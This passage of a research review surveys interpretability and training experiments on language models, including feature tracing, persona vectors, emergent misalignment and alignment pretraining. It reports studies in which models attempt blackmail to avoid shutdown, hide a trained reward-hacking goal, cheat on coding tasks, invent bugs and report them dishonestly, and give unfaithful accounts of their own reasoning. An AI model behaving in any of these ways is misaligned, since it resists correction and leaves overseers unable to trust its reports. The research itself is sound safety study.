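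Calling a model a "compressed copy" is most misleading as a description of what it can do. Chinchilla compresses photographs that its weights don't contain, and Song and Ye's Transformers solve division problems that were never in their training set. If Li is right, this kind of skill has also improved the most at a given model size, while the number of obscure facts stored per parameter has hardly changed. A newer model of the same size would then probably reason better than the old one, but it probably still wouldn't know the captain's birth year.

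## Experiments inside trained networks

Counting bits can show how much a network stores, but not how it arrives at a particular answer. To learn that, researchers intervene inside the network and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Some results fit one of the three views, and others fit none especially well.

### Changing a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes ferries from trains. She runs it on a few hundred sentences about each and records the vector $h$ after one of the middle layers. The simplest candidate for a "ferry direction" is the difference between the two averages:

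$$v = \bar h_{\text{ferry}} - \bar h_{\text{train}}$$

For a new sentence, $v \cdot h$ gives a score that should be higher for ferries. She can also add a multiple of $v$ to the vector partway through the calculation,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and let the remaining layers run. If the model was about to continue "The train leaves from" with "platform" and now continues with "pier", the direction has an effect on what the model writes.

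A high score alone is much weaker evidence. Sentences about ferries often mention water, so the direction might represent water. The network might also contain the information without using it. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink its printer had. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a driver does with the map depends on that information.

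Changing a vector along a direction has to alter the output in a way that fits what the direction supposedly stands for, since random damage also alters the output. An equally large change in a random direction shouldn't have the same effect. Even then, the altered vector may be unlike any the network would produce by itself, so an effect that requires a very large change is less convincing.

Single units are seldom good candidates for such experiments because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of the network with 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to which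 others and to the output. Because the trace describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing the same features there.

For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised phrase about Dallas couldn't explain.

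### Two routes to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer "36+59=" in one pass, without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of features that work on the sum in parallel. One group makes an estimate, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". The other group works out the last digit exactly, going from "a 6 plus a 9" to "a sum ending in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

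The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text doesn't look like arithmetic. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

This differs from both the calculator Chiang had in mind and a memorised list of sums. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a network saves a lot of space by learning the table of last digits and using it wherever an addition comes up. The version of the compression view in which saving space leads to general rules gives some reason to expect this. The network view doesn't predict it either way.

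The navigation view better explains what the model wrote when asked how it had got 95. The model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace for this answer contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before, and no sign of carrying. People usually explain addition by carrying, so the model had written a plausible account of a calculation it hadn't done. An explanation given afterwards is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. This doesn't undermine the case for monitoring written reasoning on long tasks, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer.

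### Choosing the rhyme first

In another experiment, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model picks one word at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they instead activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the "rabbit" poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other position. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison.

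None of the three views specifically predicted this. The tape machine also prints one word at a time, but it draws each word from complete texts, so the probability of "like" already depends on how the line could end. A network that approximates these probabilities well would benefit from working out possible endings early. Training can teach it to do this because later positions use the vectors from earlier ones, so an error at the end of a line also changes the calculations at its beginning. However, Bottou and Schölkopf's account doesn't imply that the network would store candidate words at the line break.

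The result also complicates Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, in which the model hasn't chosen an object. Here the model has several candidate words, and favours one, before the text contains any sign of them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead. In the other poems, their substitute model may have lacked the right features, or the original model may have chosen the words without planning.

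### Declining by default

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When given a plain sentence about him to continue, without a question or an assistant role, it makes up an answer (pickleball). So post-training has added something that stops the model from making up an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. A name the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer "basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

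When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to produce a refusal, and many effects required changes far larger than the features' usual values. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

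The circuit also explains an error that occurred without intervention. The model attributed a famous paper on image recognition to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who didn't write it. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The model declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

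So the network contains a signal about its knowledge, and the signal affects what it writes. The claim that truth plays no role in a model's output doesn't predict this. Bottou and Schölkopf could reply that declining to answer is also part of a story, in which a careful assistant doesn't recognise a name. That seems right, but the network has to distinguish names it has learned about from names it hasn't to tell that story well, and doing so makes its statements true more often. Their narrower claim still holds, because the network doesn't check anything against the world.

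The compression view comes closest to predicting the circuit's weakness. Familiarity roughly measures how often a name occurred in the training text, which is a good guide to whether the model has stored facts about the person but a poor guide to whether it has stored any particular fact. This leads to the testable prediction that the model will often decline to give the birth year of an obscure ferry captain, and will be more likely to invent one for a famous captain whose birth year the training text hardly mentions.

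### Directions for character traits

Circuits of this kind concern single answers, but developers also worry about how a model behaves across many conversations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looks for directions that correspond to traits, mainly malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, a language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The researchers run a small open model under both sets and, as in the ferry example, take the difference between its average vectors. This difference is the persona vector.

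Adding the vector made the models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) show more of the trait, and subtracting it made them show less. The score along the vector at the end of a prompt also helped predict how the reply would turn out. When further training changed a model's character, the change tended to appear along the matching vector. Subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but could make the model less capable. Adding it during training worked better, probably because the weights then had to change less in that direction.

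The navigation view treats the assistant as one character among many, so it might have led us to expect that a model would represent traits as something it can turn up or down. The method is limited as a lie detector because a vector for making things up can show that a reply is likely to contain inventions, but not which sentence is false. The method also finds only traits that somebody thought to describe.

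### The words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked more generally whether some of a model's internal states have a special role in reasoning. They borrowed the idea from a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and a small "workspace" makes selected information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

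Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a vector would make the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the vector at one position affects the final vectors at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

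Treating $J_\ell h_\ell$ as the network's last vector gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Unlike Golden's matrices, which are exact for one sentence but useless for others, $J_\ell$ is an approximation that works for any sentence. $J_\ell$ also gives each word its own direction in each layer. A vector's "J-space" part is the part that a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

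The main experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vector and left the rest unchanged. For example, a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would now have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed to 6.

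On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, typically by about 17% of its layers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. This timing is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer.

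In another test, the researchers built a direction for each concept from averages instead of using the lens to find it. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. The first row of the table is for a task in which the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it.

| Task | Measure of success | Word directions from the lens | J-space part | Remainder |
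|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item | New item among the five likeliest words | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a two-step question | New answer is the likeliest word | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part made up about 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. In the second task, the remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space in later layers. So most of what a network represents about a spider seems to have little direct influence on this kind of reasoning.

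Not every task depends on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position barely affected accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tests, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero when the removal covered enough layers. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

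Anthropic's summary for general readers describes this as a model that still talks normally and recalls simple facts but has lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". But TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was among the tasks on which performance fell sharply, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Objections to the workspace

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the theory's main proponents, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely, an effect called ignition, but the first draft they read hadn't shown this in the model. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active words compared with three or four items in human working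 memory. It has no dedicated units, and it lacks the feedback loops that keep a thought active in the brain.

The researchers added experiments in response. When they fed the model blends of two country names, the vector in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once, so the 25 active words probably include many that belong to the same idea. Dehaene and colleagues accept that this suggests a limited capacity but still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated. The absence of feedback loops follows directly from the network's equations.

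Whether "workspace" is the right name matters less here than whether the causal results hold. One worry is circularity, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so a swap is bound to have some effect on what the model says. The researchers concede this for simple reports. It doesn't explain why swapping "France" for "China" can change the capital, the language and the continent to match, each in a different prompt. (This worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 with a stronger swap.)

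The other worry is that Anthropic chose the commentators and was studying its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The commentary includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind. He reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Claude.

### Invented languages

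Testing whether models use abstractions doesn't require access to their weights. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving them any sample sentences. The rules of these languages conflict with common patterns in real text. The title refers to a well-known description of language models as parrots that repeat likely word sequences. The study tests a strong version of this idea, that word co-occurrence and surface grammar can explain everything a model writes.

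A language in which every noun means its opposite illustrates how the test works (this example isn't from the study). A correct sentence about a ferry that sails by day would mention the night, next to words that usually go with daytime. A model that relied on familiar word combinations would get it wrong, because the right word can be worked out only from the description.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule, nearly always with three wordings of the instructions. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output, as Ku and colleagues would predict from the training objective.

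This is good evidence against the strong parrot claim and against the crudest form of the compression view, in which a model can only return blurred pieces of its training text. But it is only an existence proof, because the researchers chose models that had done well enough in preliminary tests and report results for only some of their planned rules. They also accept that everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. The result is also consistent with the navigation view, because the description of a language is the opening of a text in which its rules hold.

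The study can't show what happens inside the models, but Lindsey and colleagues partly answer that question for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, most of the important features are the same in all three languages. When they replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was using. Abstract features like these could help a model follow an unfamiliar rule, but nobody has traced them through the invented-language tasks.

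### Detecting and correcting failures from inside

If a failure has a recognisable pattern inside the network, a developer could watch for the pattern and perhaps remove it. This is the main practical hope of the network view, and Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence for it so far.

Researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't blackmail anyone in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words that suggest a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the other 167, so its good behaviour didn't depend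 entirely on suspecting a test, but a developer who read only the original replies would have overestimated how reliable that behaviour was.

The lens also revealed traces of goals that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit an automated grader's known biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on unrelated questions, but never in that of a comparison model. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and this had led it to misbehave in other ways. When it started to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly".

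There is also some evidence that failures can be corrected, which is harder than detecting them. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write good answers when someone interrupts a task and asks it to reflect on its principles, then tested it without asking it to reflect. On 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them. On a second test, where instructions told the model to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of directions raised it only to 0.23.

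However, the researchers behind these successes usually knew what they were looking for. In one case, Opus 4.5 received false search results, and the lens showed "fake" and "fraud" because the model had correctly recognised the deception. In another, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and made one up, and the lens also showed "fake". An alarm triggered by that word would go off in both cases. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so someone still has to work out who is deceiving whom.

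### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even for these examples, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their traces take the attention shares as given, so they can't show why one position attends to another, which was a crucial step in the example with opposites.

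An explanation may also hold for one prompt but not for a similar one. The same paper examines a model trained to please a biased grader. In one response, the model added an unrequested rhyme about its own poem, and suppressing the features for the grader's biases cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another, it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias features contributed little to this answer, which came mostly from ordinary cooking features that training had linked directly to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables" but left the stronger link in place.

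It is also unclear whether each property has a single direction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusing harmful requests involves several dozen features, which fall into loose groups. Other researchers describe refusal as a cone, meaning a range of directions that can each produce it, so blocking one may leave the rest. The features for finding opposites and for finding synonyms don't point in opposite directions, and researchers had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal strength to turn the first task into the second. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem because it only has directions for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no direction for "prompt injection".

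Interpretability researchers can reasonably reply that an intervention on a group of directions is as informative as an intervention on one, provided that they predict its effect beforehand. They can add that low coverage doesn't make the successful cases false, and that a single clear case of planning refutes the claim that models never plan. Different methods also sometimes agree. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find planned rhymes in a later Claude model. When they swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the model changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning".

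I think these replies succeed as a defence of the science, but safety often requires evidence that something is absent. If training has made a harmful behaviour automatic, a model might carry it out without using the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method finds nothing wrong, suspicion that a model is dangerous should fall only slightly. Finding "secretly" in the middle layers during a routine coding task gives a developer a good reason to delay a release, but without such a finding the developer still needs the same tests, limits on access and outside checks.

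## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Changing a direction inside a trained network shows what the direction does, but not how training produced it. To find that out, researchers train copies of a model on different texts and compare how they behave. If a model writes characters, as the navigation view holds, then teaching it one thing a character does should also change other things that character does. A separate question is whether a model still writes characters after reward training has taught it to earn points.

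### Insecure code and malicious answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model went on to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, one of which asked what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. (An answer is misaligned, roughly, if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or recommends something illegal or unethical.)

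Two control experiments help explain this. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, such as for a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reviews these results, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers didn't. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make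 money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

### What flawed code implies about its writer

The navigation view can explain why the request for a class makes a difference. Suppose that before training, the assistant in the model's text is a helpful expert with a probability of 99.9% and a saboteur with a probability of 0.1%. If nobody asks for a flaw, the expert writes flawed code one time in 100 and the saboteur nine times in ten. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each character after some flawed code:

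$$P(\text{saboteur} \mid \text{code}) = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})\,P(\text{code} \mid \text{saboteur})}{\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{code} \mid c)}$$

The probability that the writer is a saboteur rises from 0.1% to 8% after one flawed program and to 89% after two. A saboteur would also give bad answers to questions about money or world government, so the effect should spread to those topics. But if the user asks for flawed code, both characters will supply it nine times in ten, so the programs are not evidence of which one is writing, and the saboteur's probability stays at 0.1%.

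These numbers are invented, and training adjusts weights instead of applying Bayes' rule, but log loss pushes the model in the same direction. Wang and colleagues argue that strengthening a malicious character makes the flawed code more probable, so training strengthens that character, which also brings out its other habits.

They also found signs of such characters inside GPT-4o. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training and identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on text by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several others were active on sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Another group used a different method to find similar directions, the persona vectors described in the previous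 section.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. A grader rewarded wrong answers, and the model again became misaligned in unrelated areas. In its written reasoning it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it can't specify a villain's habits one by one. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the character from its training text and the reward selected it.

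In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took the features that controlled misalignment in four open models and searched a million web documents for passages that matched them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

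This result is consistent with the navigation view, though the explanation is somewhat after the fact. In the questions and answers, the assistant itself speaks the villain's lines, whereas a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is one. This also suggests that the Purifiers in Bottou and Schölkopf's essay, who want to remove unwanted stories, may be concentrating on the wrong texts, since a small set of bad replies in the assistant's own voice seems to be more dangerous than a large collection of crime novels.

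### Other explanations for the same results

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that further training wears away the good behaviour that post-training added. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect from a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had little such behaviour to lose. Erosion may still contribute. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training seems to offer some protection.

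*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. If training only selects a darker character for the assistant, the model should still be able to play a kind teacher when asked. If training damages that ability, the model's kind teacher and its villain should become more alike. To test this, researchers had models fill in questionnaires while playing various people. They also found that the vectors inside a model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than those in the original model or in one trained on secure code, especially in the last layers. Both changes could happen at once, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

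Someone who takes the network view might explain these results without the idea of a character. Changing the model along one direction that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely could be easier for gradient descent than learning a separate rule about Python. This would also explain why the damage is so easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers lowered it to 0.5%. But the network view gives no reason to expect identical code to have different effects depending on why the user wanted it, unless we add that the direction represents a kind of character. The class experiment is therefore the best evidence that the idea of a character helps explain these results.

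The villainous answers may owe a lot to artificial training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming problems, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who tested only for villainous answers would have missed this. The "toxic persona" feature did become more active in this model. It also became more active when as little as 5% of a training set was bad, whereas the test detected a problem only with about 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

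### Text about how AI behaves

If the assistant is a character, the text about AI in a model's training data should affect how the assistant behaves. "You are an AI assistant" is the opening of a text about AI, and on the navigation view the model continues it as such texts usually go. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most documents about AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

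They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents described situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
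|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is strong evidence that text about AI affects a model's choices. The drop from 40% to 6% is more convincing than the drop from 45% to 9%, because it was measured on scenarios the model had read no documents about. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% might come from a model with no preference. The extra text also made no difference on the scenarios in the last column.

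Post-training reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about bad AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to text about bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, which would be another argument against simply removing such text from the training data.

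The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, that they had rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. These helped far less than the documents about difficult choices. One reason may be that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery. Another is that the successful documents resembled the test. The result fits Bottou and Schölkopf's use of the word "fiction", because they count news reports and textbooks as stories too, but it is awkward for anyone who takes the word literally.

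The models were small, and choosing between two printed options differs greatly from acting. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for most conditions and used no reinforcement learning. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites some evidence from another task, an experiment in which documents stating that language models cheat for rewards made models cheat more, and documents stating the opposite made them cheat less.

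### How firmly a character holds

Researchers disagree about when a model should learn its character. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of the training documents, written in the first person by an imaginary assistant with a fixed set of values. Including these comments throughout training improved the model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding them only near the end didn't. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text.

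Late comments were enough to help a model resist users who try to trick it into giving harmful answers. The benefits also shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the assistant in the comments. We would expect this if pretraining supplies the characters and post-training determines which of them answers the user.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how easily later training can override such a character. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter and the highest profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second run, they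 changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after that run.

A reader who treated the examples as evidence about a character might well reach the same conclusion. Each of the 164 shows a dispatcher breaking the charter for money, while the other 98% fit both motives and so don't help decide between them. The result is therefore consistent with the navigation view, and it shows that reading about a character influences the model only weakly compared with examples of what the character does. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would not have noticed the change.

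The same model also did not reliably follow rules that the later examples left out. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on text about the charter.

Reward training also weakened the charter's effect. Without written reasoning, a model trained on documents about the charter was only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than one that wasn't. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, likewise found that training a model to have good character slowed but didn't prevent its learning to answer harmful requests when rewarded for it. Adding documents also seems to give little protection against emergent misalignment, the spread of bad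 behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that the documents didn't protect models that had learned to cheat for rewards, and Tice and colleagues got negative results when they tested their own approach against emergent misalignment.

So describing a good assistant in the training text is a useful starting point if the later examples and rewards agree with the description. A developer who carefully describes an honest booking agent but then rewards every completed booking should expect the model to pursue bookings even when that means being dishonest.

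### Training with and without novels

None of these experiments shows what ordinary fiction contributes. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, studied this question with BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one copy on two billion words of Wikipedia, and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus half a billion words of novels, mostly in popular genres such as romance and fantasy.

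On passages from novels, the copy trained on novels correctly guessed 66% of the hidden words and the other copy 54%. This is unsurprising, and the compression view also predicts it. More interestingly, although the copy trained on novels did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall (63% against 65%), it was better there at predicting pronouns such as "she" and "them", words connected with conversation, and "could" and "would". It was worse at some proper names, such as "Michelle". Roland and So conclude that a model trained on novels learns to keep track of people over several sentences, and learns how people talk, want things and judge one another.

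About half the sentences written by the copy trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what somebody thought or did. The copy trained only on Wikipedia wrote in the style of an encyclopedia. One of its sentences gives exact dates for 1902 elections to India's Lok Sabha, a house of parliament that didn't exist until half a century later.

A model that had never read a novel confabulated that sentence. Removing novels from the training text would therefore not stop a model from making false statements, because it can fill an encyclopedia entry with invented details just as easily. Bottou and Schölkopf's claim that models write fiction is about how models produce text, and doesn't depend on whether the models have read any fiction.

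We can learn little about chatbots from the study, since BERT is small, has no post-training and doesn't hold conversations. Roland and So also didn't test how either copy behaves. Their results make it plausible that novels help chatbots sound like people, but nobody has trained a modern assistant with and without novels to test this.

### Counting attempts

Some of the reinforcement learning experiments above rewarded bad behaviour. Developers mostly use it to improve reasoning, and what it adds there is disputed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward-trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. Their measure, called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving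 the problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt can still be almost certain to solve it at least once in a few hundred. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%, so the model's pass@256 is about 99.4%.

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

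| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another test, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

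The researchers checked whether the base models had reached their correct answers by guessing. They read a base model's solutions to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. On programming problems, a solution had to pass a series of tests, which is almost impossible by luck. A base model also gave the reward-trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

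By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. This fits the navigation view, because the solutions are new text to learn from, whereas a reward only scores text the model has produced itself.

### Can reward create a new ability?

Others have reported that reward training can take a model beyond its base model. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with rewards for much longer than usual and found that it solved some kinds of problem on which the starting model failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to go beyond the base model, by choosing the order of the training problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their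 result.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It drew answers from base models without further training. Its method favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, instead of choosing each token separately. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, this method came close to the results of reward training and sometimes exceeded them. If better sampling is enough to get these results, the reasoning must already have been in the base model.

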